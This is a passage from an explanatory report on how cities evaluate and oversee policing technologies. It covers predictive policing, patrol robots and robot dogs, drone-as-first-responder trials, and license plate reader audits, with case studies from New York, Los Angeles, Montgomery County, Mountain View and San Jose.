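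The best reply is that careful users don't forecast drug offences. The Los Angeles trial covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which police mostly learn about from victims. If residents of two neighbourhoods each report 50 burglaries next month and patrols discover almost none, the records will be about equal wherever the patrols go, and the old imbalance will fade. If patrols deter burglars, fewer crimes will be recorded where they go, and the software would then send fewer patrols there. Mohler and colleagues suggest adding patrol times to the model to correct for this.

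The available evidence mostly supports that reply for property crime. The Markup compared forecasts with arrests in 11 departments and found that arrest rates in flagged places were the same on days the software flagged them as on other days. According to the inspector general's summary, a follow-up to the Los Angeles trial found more arrests in the software's boxes but attributed them to the higher crime there. Neither result rules out a slow build-up over years.

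Victims' reports can also be skewed without any feedback. Fewer than half of violent and property crimes in the United States were reported to the police in 2022, and an earlier federal report found that Black, Latino and poorer victims were more likely to report than white and richer ones. Software trained on those reports would overstate the difference in crime between these groups' neighbourhoods. That may partly explain why The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) found that PredPol was more likely to predict crime in areas with fewer white residents. Real differences in crime could produce the same pattern, and police records alone aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

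The reply does not work for lists of people. In both Chicago and Los Angeles, arrests and police contacts raised a person's score, and a high score gave officers a reason to seek that person out. A city that uses such a list should at least exclude any contact that the list prompted.

### From prediction to "patrol management"

Los Angeles ended the list in 2019, according to Courthouse News' *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools*. The police scrapped the rest of LASER the same year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD’s data-driven culture under scrutiny amid scandal over fake gang identifications* (2020). They stopped using PredPol in 2020, citing the pandemic's effect on their budget. Santa Cruz, California, one of PredPol's first customers, banned predictive policing that year. Elgin and Plainfield also dropped the software, and Kent's police had done so in 2018, even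 though it scored well in the silent test.

Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which had bought HunchLab in 2018, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved its customers to ResourceRouter, the patrol software SoundThinking still sells. SoundThinking said it had not bought Geolitica's crime-prediction code. Before closing, Geolitica had begun to sell a broader platform for managing patrols. It offered San Ramon, California, three levels of service, and only the most expensive included automatic daily guidance on where to patrol. San Ramon chose the cheapest, which let the police see where officers had been and set their own patrol locations.

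That may be the better purchase, since a department that doesn't know where its officers go can't tell whether a forecast helped. But "patrol management" can also include forecasts, so a city that bans or reviews predictive policing should define it by what the software does. Britain is moving towards more forecasting. In August 2025 the government announced funding for an AI-assisted crime map of England and Wales, which it wants in operation by 2030.

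Forecasts can also help people other than the police. Newark, New Jersey, used risk terrain modelling, which identifies features of a place associated with crime, and found that many aggravated assaults happened in vacant lots. A housing organisation used the results to decide which lots to build on first, and community groups turned others into well-lit green spaces. ResourceRouter and Geolitica's platform were both advertised as able to include elements of this method. A city that buys such a tool only to direct patrol cars may never share the results with its housing department.

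## Testing patrol robots and police drones

Patrol robots and drones are meant to spare officers some trips. To find out whether a machine does this, a city has to count the people needed to steer it, watch its video or walk beside it.

### What the machines do alone and what they cost

Knightscope's K5 works more independently than most police robots. It weighs 398 pounds, rolls along a set route at up to three miles an hour, steers around obstacles and recharges itself, according to the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024). Its cameras stream and store video, and a heat sensor can warn staff of dangerously high temperatures. People still have to answer its help button, decide whether something on the video matters, and stop a crime.

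A robot dog needs an operator the whole time it is in use. The usual model is Spot, from Boston Dynamics, which keeps its balance on stairs and rough ground while someone steers it with a tablet. Its arm can open doors semi-autonomously. To move a suspected bomb, the operator controls the arm manually from up to nearly a mile away, according to TechSpot's *Seattle police bomb squad buys $360,000 Spot robot dog* (2026).

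In a "drone as first responder" program, a city stations drones around town and staff launch them remotely when a call comes in, according to the Criminal Justice Technology Testing and Evaluation Center's *Drone as First Responder*. In Montgomery County, Maryland, pilots listen to 911 calls live, so they can launch before a dispatcher has processed them. Operators on rooftops have to keep the drones in sight.

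At the K5's launch, then-Mayor Eric Adams said New York was leasing the robot for $9 an hour (New York City Mayor's Office, *Transcript*, 2023). Private security guards earn an average of about $40,000 a year, roughly half what police officers earn, according to 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*. Over a working year of 2,080 hours, that is about $19 an hour for a guard and $38 for an officer, before benefits and overtime.

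| Who patrols | Cost per hour |
|---|---|
| K5 alone | $9 |
| One security guard | $19 |
| K5 and one officer | $47 |
| Two officers, no robot | $77 |
| K5 and two officers | $86 |

The robot is cheaper than a guard only if it works alone. Assigning even one officer to accompany it makes it more than twice as expensive as a guard, who can also climb stairs and calm people down.

The hourly price also depends on how many hours the robot works. San Antonio's airport considered a one-year Knightscope lease for $21,000, which comes to $2.40 an hour if the robot works around the clock and $9.60 an hour if it works six hours a night.

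### New York's subway robot

In April 2023, New York announced a seven-month pilot of the K5 patrol robot, which officials priced at about $12,250 (Fortune, 2023). At the launch in September, Mayor Adams described a shorter, two-month trial in the Times Square subway station, from midnight to 6 a.m., with an officer always present. He hoped the robot would deter crime and promised to assess its effectiveness before deciding whether to keep it.

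Sommerfeldt reports in *NYPD 'robocop' no longer patrolling following end of pilot program* that the K5 patrolled from early October to early December and that two officers had to accompany it at all times. It then sat in storage for two months. Adams had said the city would pay only while the robot was operating, but his spokesman confirmed that the city was paying for a six-month contract and would not disclose the total. If the city paid the full $12,250 for about 366 hours of patrol, the robot cost $33 an hour, or about $110 with its two officers.

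At the launch, a reporter pointed out that the officers escorting the robot cost more than its $9 an hour. Adams replied that they were there to answer the public's questions and would leave after the pilot. Escorts were a sensible way to introduce an unfamiliar machine, but they meant that the city never tested the robot patrolling alone, even though the savings depended on that. Two officers walking through a station at night may also deter crime by themselves, so a fall in crime would not have shown that the robot helped.

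The city could have alternated nights with the robot and nights with only the officers. Even then, two months in one station would probably have been too short to detect an effect on crime. Staff could still have recorded how often riders pressed the help button, how quickly someone answered, how often the robot broke down, and how often its video showed something the fixed cameras missed. Shane Ferro of the Legal Aid Society told the Daily News that the police had never explained what the K5 could do that the station's cameras weren't already doing.

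New York appears to have published no results. The New York City Department of Investigation, which audits how the police disclose surveillance technology, asked for records of the pilot's outcome. It received only a deployment plan, dated two weeks after the launch, so it could not determine whether officers had followed the police department's policy. The mayor had said the robot would not record audio, but the policy provided for keeping its video and audio for 30 days. The police retired the K5 in February 2024 and said they had no plans to use it again.

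Other cities have given up on patrol robots too. Reporters from Proof News, writing for 404 Media, found at least 21 security robot deployments since 2015, of which at least 13 had ended. Dublin, Ohio, stopped a two-year K5 pilot in a downtown park after less than ten months. In that time, the robot identified no criminal incidents and led to no tickets or arrests. Without a comparison park, that result can't show whether the robot was ineffective or deterred crime, since a robot that deters crime would also lead to few arrests.

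Salem, Oregon, had a similar problem. It tried three robots from another company in a parking garage for three months. Complaints about the garage fell sharply after the pilot ended. A police sergeant thought the drop might be a lingering effect of the robots or the result of new traffic-calming devices.

San Antonio's airport ran a more useful test by giving a K5 security robot specific jobs for one month. The robot struggled to scan badges, find its way and respond efficiently to door alarms. Those results were enough for managers to turn down the lease without crime statistics.

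### Robot dogs in New York and Los Angeles

New York police leased a Spot robot in 2020, nicknamed it Digidog and used it three times the following year. Residents and elected officials objected to its cost and its use in poor neighbourhoods. Two council members subpoenaed the records, and the police revealed that they had ended the contract, worth roughly $94,000, on 22 April 2021, according to Connecticut Public (2021).

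Adams brought Digidog back in April 2023. The city bought two for about $750,000 with money from forfeited assets, StateScoop reported. In a May 2024 report, the inspector general counted only one police deployment of the new robots, inside a residential building in July 2023. The fire department had also used a robot dog after a parking garage collapsed that April.

The public knew little about what the police had bought. The police department's published policy listed Digidog as one of several kinds of camera and left out the new robots' mechanical arms, gas detector and 3D scanner. It said there were no known health and safety issues, although Boston Dynamics warns of serious injury, tells people to stay two metres away and advises against using Spot in homes. The policy also left out a rule in an internal guide that forbids officers to arm the robot. The New York City Department of Investigation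 recommended a separate policy for Digidog.

Los Angeles has better records because its council required them in advance. In May 2023, after more than an hour of public comment against the robot, the council voted 8–4 to accept a $277,917 Spot robot, according to ABC7's *LAPD 'robot dog'* (2023). The Los Angeles Police Foundation donated it. The council required quarterly reports on each deployment, its outcome and any problems. The police limited the robot to emergencies such as hostage situations, suspected explosives and barricaded suspects, and ruled out weapons, according to LAPD's *QUGV” Quadruped Unmanned Ground Vehicle NR23126lr* (2023). A deputy chief must approve each use, NBC Los Angeles reported.

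Officers used the robot four times in its first year, according to KNX News' *When is the LAPD robot dog deployed?*. In one standoff it removed two weapons lying near a wounded man, which one of the department's older, wheeled robots had been unable to do (Hayes (2023), in *A look at the new high tech policing tools LAPD is using*). The Los Angeles Police Commission's *Quadruped Unmanned Ground Vehicle Yearly Inspection Report* (2025) describes four more uses in the year to June 2025:

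| Date | Task | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2 September 2024 | Search a property with an overgrown yard | The robot opened one door, but a camera fault kept it from opening another. Officers found nobody inside. |
| 21 December 2024 | Search an apartment for a man wanted over a sword attack | The heat camera suggested someone was under a pile of debris. The man came out and officers arrested him. |
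| 11 February 2025 | Check a shed for an armed man | He came out with a pistol and fled. The operator watched him through the robot until then, and officers caught him later. |
| 27 March 2025 | Check a building after officers had arrested a gunman | The robot found the route safe for officers. |

In three of these cases, the report explains why vegetation, rough ground or debris would have hindered a robot on tracks. That is the right comparison because the police already had other robots, so the new one should be judged by what it adds.

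The eight uses have cost about $35,000 each on average, not counting staff or repairs, and the figure will fall if the robot lasts. The police wrote the report themselves and gave no running costs. They listed the March deployment under "barricaded armed suspect", although the suspect was already in custody. A council member who read only the label would think the situation was more dangerous than it was. In September 2024 the council reduced the reports from four a year to two, which is reasonable for a machine that officers use about once a quarter.

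Seattle's police announced a robot dog in November 2026. The city council had approved the $360,000 in federal grant money for it in April, after a review of privacy and security risks. The robot dog received more scrutiny than Seattle's first drone did in 2010. But TechSpot reported that the police already planned to buy a second robot dog and had not disclosed how often they had used the first or why they needed another. Bakersfield, California, was also considering a robot dog in July, according to KUZZ's *Bakersfield Police* (2026).

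### California's military equipment law

A 2021 California law, AB 481, requires police to get approval from elected officials for robots and drones. It covers remotely piloted ground vehicles and aircraft, along with equipment such as armoured vehicles. Before buying such equipment or accepting it as a gift, a city's police must publish a policy on its use and have the council adopt the policy at a public meeting. Each year, they must report how they used the equipment, what it cost, any complaints or violations, and what they plan to buy next, and hold a public meeting on the report. The council then decides whether to renew its approval.

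This procedure required San Francisco to decide whether its police could kill someone with a robot. The police had no armed robots, but wanted to be able to send one with an explosive charge to stop a violent attacker when lives were at imminent risk and no other option would do. Dallas police had used a bomb robot this way in 2016 to kill a sniper who had shot five officers dead. On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's council, voted 8–3 to allow police to use robots this way. A week later, after protests and national news coverage, the board reversed itself, barred lethal force by robot for the time being and sent the question back to a committee.

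Supporters could cite Dallas, where a robot spared officers from approaching a gunman. Opponents feared that killing from a distance would become easier to justify, and that police would gradually do so in less extreme cases. Without the law, the police might have made this decision internally or during an emergency.

The annual reports also show what equipment police own, including 46 drones in Chula Vista, a city near San Diego, according to UAS Vision's *Inside Chula Vista's Drone Program* (2026). Police1's *San Diego approved to deploy new TAC-CAT* (2026) reports that San Diego's council voted unanimously in July 2026 to approve a robotic tactical vehicle donated by a SWAT association. Such inventories and votes give the council a regular opportunity to ask whether the equipment does any good, though they cannot establish whether it does.

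### How to measure a drone program

Drones are spreading much faster than robot dogs. *Hundreds Of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across The Country* (Lipton, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 US public safety agencies had received the federal waivers required for first-responder programs by February 2026. Tucson, Arizona, launched its program in December and expects drones to arrive in two to three minutes, according to *Ariz. city launches 'Drone as First Responder' program for emergency calls* (FireRescue1, 2026). In Canada, the Calgary Police Service began a 90-day trial in September. Several British police forces have also run trials, according to *All the Buzz About Drones as First Responders* (Police Chief Magazine).

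Police usually report how quickly the drones arrive. Oceanside, California, added two drones to its fleet after a pilot program that reportedly halved response times for its most urgent calls (Police1's *Calif. police announce expansion of DFR system* (2026)). But arrival times depend on when the clock starts. Montgomery County's police dashboard showed an average of just over one minute (WTOP's *Drones by the numbers* (2024)). A later study there timed arrivals from when the call came in and found a median of 4.6 minutes. The dashboard probably counted from a later moment, such as the launch.

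Chula Vista's reported response times also differ, by about a factor of two. The Chula Vista Police Department's *A New Approach to Mentally Ill Calls for Service in Chula Vista* (2020) reports an average of 148 seconds, while Axios' *How San Diego police are using AI-powered drones* (2025) gives four to five minutes for 911 calls. A city should measure response times from the call for both drones and officers. It should also report when the first officer arrives, because a drone can't bandage a wound or knock on a door.

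The other common measure is the share of calls that police close without sending an officer. A drone pilot may see, for example, that a reported fight has broken up. This saves work only if an officer would otherwise have gone and the pilot is right. To check the pilots' judgment, staff can compare how often people call again about the same problem within a few hours with the rate for calls that officers closed in person.

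In 2018 Chula Vista started the first US program that sends police drones to 911 calls, and most other cities follow its example. Its drones reach calls in four to five minutes, while officers take six to nine. This comparison may overstate the drones' advantage, since they can't fly in all weather and pilots may favour calls they can reach quickly. The city's 25,000 missions, reported by the trade site DroneXL (2026), show that a police department can run such a program for years. To learn what difference the drones make, a city has to compare similar calls with and without them, ideally by choosing at random which calls get a drone.

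### The first randomised trials

The criminologist Scott Mourtgos, a former police officer, ran the first randomised trial of drones as first responders in Montgomery County from December 2025 to April 2026. According to the University of South Carolina's *Early research on drones used as first responders reveals potential*, the drones flew to 652 calls and arrived in a median of 4.6 minutes, compared with 12.3 for patrol officers. When both went, the drone arrived first nearly 74% of the time. In 19.5% of deployments, the pilot decided no officer was needed.

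Almost half of the drones arrived before a dispatcher had assigned an officer. Much of the gap was therefore probably time spent waiting for a free officer, which makes drones most useful to understaffed departments. The university's summary doesn't explain what was randomised. The figures also cover only the calls to which a drone flew, so they can't show how those calls would have gone without one.

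Mourtgos also found that response times improved on calls that did not involve drones, and attributed this to patrol officers' lighter workload. That effect would be valuable, but it is surprising because the drone pilots decided that no officer was needed on only about 127 calls in five months, fewer than one a day. Drones may also have shortened the calls that officers did attend, but they would have had to save a lot of time to speed up responses across a large county.

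Suppose a drone program employs one pilot and one rooftop operator, each working ten hours a day at $38 an hour. Their wages come to $760 a day, or about $900 for each officer's trip avoided at Montgomery County's rate. An officer who spends an hour on a call costs $38 in wages. At that volume, a drone program can't pay for itself by saving patrol time, though its speed may still be worth the money. Mourtgos hopes to study automated launch stations, which could remove the need for a rooftop operator.

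San Francisco's police planned a trial that could answer some of these questions. *Trial Phoenix* (Coles, 2026) registers the design, in which the pilot flips a coin for each eligible low-priority call in one district to decide whether to send a drone. The police expected about 2,500 such calls a month and planned to run the trial for 90 days in the summer of 2026. They chose three main outcomes in advance, which makes it harder for them to highlight whichever result looks best. The outcomes are how long a call waits, how long it takes to close and how it ends. The registry entry lists no results.

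The trial also has a control district without drones. Drones may free officers to answer other calls sooner, including those that lose the coin flip, so comparing calls only within the drone district could understate the drones' effect. The coin flip is a weak point because a pilot who wants a particular call could flip again. A computer could make the choice and record it before the pilot hears any details. The police are evaluating their own program, so an outside researcher should have access to the data.

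### Keeping people out of danger

Police often justify robots by saying they keep people out of danger. This is clearly true of bomb disposal, where someone would otherwise have to walk up to the bomb. A bomb robot can be worth its price even if the squad rarely needs it. But Seattle's squad already had five robots on treads, so the $360,000 price of a robot dog there has to be justified by its use on stairs and in other places the older robots can't reach.

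The argument also applies to many armed standoffs. In Los Angeles, the robot went ahead of officers into places where a man with a gun or sword might have been hiding. Nobody can tell how many injuries this prevented, since without it officers might have waited outside or used a drone.

The K5 robot does not suit routine patrol. It took over a walk that officers make through subway stations every night, but two officers then had to protect it. The robot can also put people at risk. In 2016, a K5 rolled over a toddler's foot in a Californian shopping centre.

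Drones can make ordinary calls safer by showing officers what to expect. In one case described by Government Technology, a drone's camera showed a man lighting a cigarette with what had looked like a gun, so officers knew it was a lighter before they reached him. But a pilot could also mistake a phone for a gun and make officers more frightened when they arrive. A randomised trial could compare how often officers use force on calls with and without a drone. Because force is rare, the trial would need far more calls than Montgomery County's 652, and several cities would probably have to pool their data.

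## Checking how plate readers are used after installation

Plate readers are harder to oversee than police drones, whose video a supervisor can watch during the flight. Plate readers record every passing car, and officers search the records later, often from another city. A city therefore has to rely on settings that control who can search and on a log of the searches. In Mountain View, California, one of those settings was wrong for almost 17 months before the police noticed, even though they audited the system regularly.

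### From search to log entry

To search plate reader records, an officer enters a plate or describes a car, gives a reason and, in some departments, adds a case number. The software then searches records from the department's own cameras and those of any agency that shares data with it. The San Diego Police Department's *Second Modified Surveillance Use Policy* (2026) allowed officers to search from a laptop, phone or desktop computer, or to ask a dispatcher to do it. Tamrat reported that 1,146 people had access in March 2025.

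A single search can reach cameras across much of the country. *The High Crime of “LMAO”* (Alajaji and Maass, 2026) reports that on 7 May 2025 a Goshen police officer searched 6,474 networks with 82,413 cameras and typed "idk" ("I don't know") as the reason.

Flock gives a city one log of searches by its own officers and another of every agency's searches of the city's cameras. The website HaveIBeenFlocked publishes logs obtained through records requests. Its *Data update* (2026) reports that San Jose's police made about 238,000 searches in the 11 months from March 2025, while all agencies together searched the city's cameras about 5.3 million times in 12 months. About 95% of the searches therefore came from outside San Jose. Not every vendor has provided the second log. In California, the City of Pleasanton (2026) told its council that it could not see other agencies' searches when it installed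 its earlier Vigilant system.

Police can search only as far back as the plate records are kept. Flock's default was 30 days until August 2026, when the company announced a cut to seven days. Police can still keep records for up to a year if an elected official or governing body approves. A short retention period protects drivers even from an officer who lies about the reason for a search, because the old records no longer exist. But police also lose evidence of crimes that victims discover late, unless an officer has already saved the records for a case.

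Default settings matter because many departments never change them. Flock let agencies require a case number from July 2025 and added an automatic review of searches in April 2026. *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026), a Washington Post article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that only about a third of Flock's 7,000 police customers were using the review by August, when the company said it would make both mandatory. Chief executive Garrett Langley said he had hoped local lawmakers would require them first. Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project welcomed the change but thought such safeguards should be law. Flock could also loosen the rules for all 7,000 agencies in a single update.

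### Mountain View

Mountain View's council approved a pilot of Flock plate readers in May 2024. Under city policy, other California agencies needed permission from the city's police to search the data, and about 75 had it. State law bars sharing plate data with federal and out-of-state agencies.

Mountain View's first camera went live on 14 August 2024 with two settings turned on that the police say they did not know about. "National lookup" opened the city's data to agencies across the country, and "statewide lookup" opened it to agencies across California. National lookup stayed on until November, when the city still had only one camera. The agencies that searched the data included federal firearms investigators, two Air Force bases and a national recreation area in Nevada, according to the city's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026).

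Statewide lookup stayed on until 5 January 2026 and affected 29 of Mountain View's 30 cameras. The Mountain View Voice (2026) found that more than 250 agencies without permission made roughly 600,000 searches from December 2024 to December 2025. Most of the officers who ran them were probably searching many cities at once and may never have thought about Mountain View. But any of the searches could have revealed when and where one of the city's cameras had recorded a car. Nobody can tell whether the federal searches revealed this, because Flock kept no record of their results.

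The Voice had asked for the search logs in July 2025. Until then, police audits had focused on the city's own officers. The department had also checked outside access at random intervals and found no violations. A deeper review, prompted partly by the newspaper's request, then found the two settings. Police Chief Mike Canfield disclosed them on 29 January 2026, more than three weeks after his department switched off statewide lookup. "Why wasn't it caught sooner? I couldn't tell you," he said. He shut down all the cameras on 2 February, and the council voted unanimously on 24 February to end the contract.

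The city and Flock disagree about who was responsible. The city says Flock turned on national lookup without permission. The Palo Alto Daily Post's *Mountain View Council votes to get rid of license plate cameras* (2026) quotes a Flock spokeswoman as saying that settings "are always under the control of the agency". The Mountain View Voice reported that an administrator could change either setting with a single click, but that Flock had no log of such changes at the time and so could not say who had made them. Canfield told the council that Flock had never mentioned the settings in its meetings or training.

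Police in Lynnwood, Washington, had a similar experience, which makes Mountain View's account more plausible. They launched 25 cameras on 29 June 2025 and soon learned that a nationwide search feature, enabled by Flock, allowed more access than they had authorised. They had Flock disable it on 8 July, according to Techdirt. The problem lasted nine days in Lynnwood and almost 17 months in Mountain View. Flock may well have caused the error, but the Mountain View police bear much of the blame for the delay. If they had compared the agencies in the log with their list of about 75 approved ones, they would probably have found the problem by early 2025.

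Approval did not guarantee proper use either. El Cajon's police, who had permission, searched Mountain View's data about 7,000 times in the same 13 months. California's attorney general sued El Cajon in October 2025 for allegedly sharing plate data with out-of-state agencies. Mountain View removed El Cajon's access on 30 January, after the Voice asked about it. An approved agency can also search on behalf of an unapproved one, and the log would show only the approved agency's name.

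Canfield said Flock had not delivered the system "required by our contract", and the city considered seeking a partial refund of the $154,650 it had paid. Without a record of who changed the settings, a breach would be hard to prove. Flock's contracts do not guarantee complete logs or accurate agency names, according to HaveIBeenFlocked. Flock's standard terms also let the company keep anonymised data derived from a city's records after the contract ends, according to a memo by Berkeley's Police Accountability Board (City of Berkeley, 2026). The Mountain View police concluded that a city should appoint a dedicated auditor and check every permission and log before a system goes live.

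### Cities that kept the cameras and changed the rules

Two weeks after Mountain View's vote, San Jose's council voted unanimously to keep its 474 cameras under tighter rules. It cut how long the city keeps the data from a year to 30 days and banned cameras outside places of worship, consulates, abortion clinics and clinics that offer gender-affirming care. Other agencies requesting data must now state the type of crime and a case number. If they have no data agreement with San Jose, a senior officer must approve the request, San José Spotlight reported.

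The shorter retention period is probably the most reliable of these rules, since it works no matter who searches or why. The ban on cameras at sensitive locations is weaker because a camera one street away can still record the same visitors. The case-number rule covers the outside agencies that make most of the searches, but San Jose's auditors can't open another department's files to check whether the case is real.

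Nick Hidalgo of the ACLU, which is suing San Jose with other groups, called the safeguards encouraging but wants police to get a warrant for searches. Officers would have to persuade a judge before the search, whereas an auditor reads their reason afterwards. With 5.3 million searches a year, a warrant rule would force police to search far less often. That would prevent many improper searches, but police would also lose quick searches that help solve crimes.

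San Jose's police say their audits found no use of the data that broke city policy or state law. But officers gave a case number for only 25.7% of 133,495 searches between July and early December 2025, according to another HaveIBeenFlocked release, so an auditor would have had little to check the rest against. Limits on outside agencies also cannot prevent misuse by the department's own officers. In September 2026 it fired an officer accused of using Flock to track a domestic violence victim for her abuser, according to the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests Dozens of Times*.

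Oklahoma City's council instead used its Flock contract to regulate how city police can access the data, adding an amendment when it renewed the contract by five votes to three on 18 August 2026. *City Council votes to renew contract for controversial Flock cameras* (Smothers, 2026) reports that this was the third renewal since 2023 and the first with such rules. No resident spoke in favour of Flock, and only one of the five members who voted yes openly supported the contract. Because the rules are part of the contract, the council can review them whenever it considers another renewal.

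Rules for a city's own police do not cover most of the people who search its cameras. Bluffton, South Carolina, has civilian audits, software that flags unusual searches and a public website, but these do not cover thousands of outside agencies, according to *Bluffton Audits Its Own Searches. It Cannot Audit the Other 4,000 Agencies* (2026), an article on DeFlock The USA, a site that campaigns against the cameras.

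### What a random audit can find

Suppose that 1% of a city's searches are improper and an auditor picks 300 at random. The chance that all 300 are proper is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%. The sample therefore includes at least one improper search with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The auditor also has to recognise an improper search. If an officer looks up a former girlfriend and types "investigation" as the reason, the entry looks like thousands of others. The table shows how much this matters when 1% of searches are improper.

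| Improper searches the auditor would recognise | Chance of finding at least one in 300 | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 299 |
| Half | 78% | 598 |
| One in ten | 26% | 2,995 |

If every false reason is convincing, even reading the whole log won't reveal them. The auditor has to open the case file and check that the case existed when the officer searched, that the officer had a reason to work on it, and that the car was connected to it. If an auditor had sampled 300 of San Jose's searches from late 2025, about 223 would have had no case number to look up.

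A citywide sample is also a poor way to find one dishonest officer. If someone had made 100 improper searches among San Jose's 133,495, a random sample of 300 would have had only a 20% chance of including any of them. Sampling each officer separately works better. If 100 of an officer's 500 searches are improper, a random sample of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one of them. Checking ten searches for each of San Diego's 1,146 users would mean reviewing 11,460 searches a year, or about 220 a week. San Diego's police agreed to move from quarterly to weekly audits in December 2025, so they could have spread these checks across the year.

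Auditors also need a log whose past entries don't change. HaveIBeenFlocked compared two copies of San Jose's log for the same three weeks of August 2025, which the police had exported 23 days apart. About 13% of the entries in the earlier copy were missing from the later one, which contained a similar number of new entries. The cause is unknown. It may be harmless, since the changes were spread evenly over the three weeks, but a city should download the log regularly and keep its own copies.

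Finally, someone has to report what an audit finds. San Diego's police said in their 2024 surveillance report that no one had accessed plate data without authorisation, despite the breach that January. Tamrat reported that at the council hearing in December 2025, the police chief addressed the breach only after a council member asked about it. An auditor who reports directly to the council would make such omissions less likely.

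### Other ways to catch misuse

The Washington Post counted at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of misusing plate readers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In 26 cases, investigators said the officers were spying on partners, former partners, those people's new partners or women they wanted to meet. Langley argues that the cases show Flock's logs help catch abuse. The logs did help catch these officers, but the count can't establish how many others misused plate readers without being caught.

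Requiring officers to give a better reason for each search helps only a little. Flock said in June 2025 that a new tool would block impermissible searches, but the tool accepted "investigation" and even "hehehe" as reasons, according to an ACLU analysis quoted in Slashdot's *Flock's 'Creepy Cameras' Remain Major Threat to Privacy Despite Small Recent Changes*. The company later switched to a menu of acceptable reasons, but an officer can still pick a false one. A mandatory case number is a stronger check because an auditor can look it up, though officers can enter the number of a real but unrelated case.

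Software can look for patterns in searches instead of reading the reasons officers give. Flock's Audit Assistance, for example, flags an officer who searches for one plate under several case numbers (Kantra, 2026). A sheriff in Georgia credited it with exposing three deputies. The police department in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees over misuse it had learned about through Flock's audit function, according to *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026).

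These are real successes, but Flock keeps the tool's criteria secret so that officers can't evade them. Isaacs advises against replacing human audits with the tool until there is evidence that it works. A city could test it by having a trusted employee stage suspicious searches and counting how many the tool flags. The alerts should also go to someone outside the police, because in some towns the chief runs the Flock account, and some chiefs have lost their jobs or faced charges over misuse.

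People outside the police have caught officers too. A Milwaukee officer accused of repeatedly looking up a former partner entered "investigation" every time. One of the victims found the searches by checking her own plate on HaveIBeenFlocked, according to IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed as Officers Face Allegations of Using Licence Plate Data*. This check would not work with San Jose's published logs, because the police redacted the plates. However, publishing the full logs could warn suspects and reveal where the police are focusing. A city could let people ask an independent office whether a search of their plate was proper, without telling them about an active investigation.

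A search can be questionable even when the officer gives the true reason for it. According to EFF, school police in Buford, Georgia, ran more than 375 searches between January 2025 and March 2026 to check whether pupils lived in the district, which was over half of all their searches. They logged this purpose openly, and school officials defended it. An auditor would have found nothing wrong unless the rules prohibited this use, so a city needs to decide which offences justify a search. Flock announced in August 2026 that customers would be able to set such limits for outside agencies, for instance by allowing searches about homicide but not immigration.

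### What the success figures leave out

San Diego's police credited plate readers with assisting more than 600 investigations, and cited over 420 arrests, at least 20 recovered guns and $5.8 million in recovered property. According to Tamrat, the city had committed about $4.97 million to 500 streetlights with plate readers by the end of 2025. If the arrests cover the same period and all of them depended on the plate readers, each cost about $11,800. If police would have made three-quarters of them anyway, each additional arrest cost about $47,300. The money also paid for the streetlights' video cameras, so the plate readers alone cost less.

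The police figures do not show which estimate is closer. A plate reader may have "assisted" by providing the only lead, or by confirming what a witness had already told a detective. Detectives also tend to search for a car when they already have a plate or a description, and such cases are easier to solve with or without cameras. If a city compares cases in which police used plate readers with cases in which they didn't, the cameras will therefore look more effective than they are.

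Mountain View's figures have the same weakness. Canfield said the system had helped in 194 burglary cases and helped identify or arrest 41 suspects. At about $3,800 per suspect, that would be a good price if police could not have found them otherwise, but "helped" could include cases they would have solved anyway. Flock says its cameras help police investigate a million crimes a year. The company also records 20 billion scans a month, or about 240,000 for each of those crimes. Even if the company's count is right, it doesn't measure how many crimes police solved because of a scan.

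San Jose's police chief, Paul Joseph, told his council that plate readers had made more of his detectives' cases solvable. A better test of that claim is the clearance rate for all crimes of a given type, whether or not detectives used the cameras. A city could install cameras in randomly chosen areas first and compare clearance rates there with those in areas still waiting for cameras. San Diego could compare how its clearance rate for car theft changed after its shutdown in November 2026 with the change over the same period in nearby cities that kept their cameras.

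A study of whether plate readers help police solve more car thefts needs many cases. If police normally solve 10% of car thefts and the cameras raise that to 14%, researchers need about 1,000 thefts with cameras and 1,000 without for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A simpler option for a small city like Mountain View is to have detectives write down the leads they already have before each search, then note whether the search produced a new one. Their judgement might be biased, but the city would at least know how often a plate reader supplied the first useful lead.

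### Misread plates and wrongful stops

Success figures also leave out drivers whom police stop by mistake. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that has challenged plate readers in court, lists more than 200 incidents, including wrongful stops and detentions, in *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026). Measuring how common such stops are would also require the total number of alerts and stops.

Even when software reads 99% of plates correctly, a much larger share of its alerts can be wrong. Suppose such software scans a million cars, 100 of them wanted. It correctly reads the plates of 99 wanted cars and misreads about 10,000 of the others. If one in 200 of those misread plates happens to match a wanted plate, the system sends 50 false alerts along with 99 correct ones, so about a third of its alerts are wrong.

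Officers can catch most of these errors by comparing the photo with the actual plate before they stop a car. They should also ask a dispatcher whether the car is still wanted, since a correct reading can match an outdated list. If officers record the result of both checks and whether they made a stop, the city can calculate its own rates of false alerts and wrongful stops.

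## Renewing, replacing or ending a contract

Records of searches, false alerts and wrongful stops are most useful before a contract comes up for renewal, while the city can still use them to decide whether to keep the vendor, switch to another or stop using the technology. Switching can take longer than officials expect. Chicago turned off ShotSpotter in September 2024 and was still looking for a replacement in December 2026.

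### Before the contract expires

The first deadline is the last day to give notice, which may fall months before the contract ends. If the contract renews automatically, as Redwood City's contract with Flock would have, a city that misses that day is committed to another term. A termination for convenience clause lets the city end the contract at other times, usually after a notice period. Santa Cruz Local (2026) reported that Santa Cruz, California, voted on 13 January 2026 to end its Flock contract, which then ran until 12 February.

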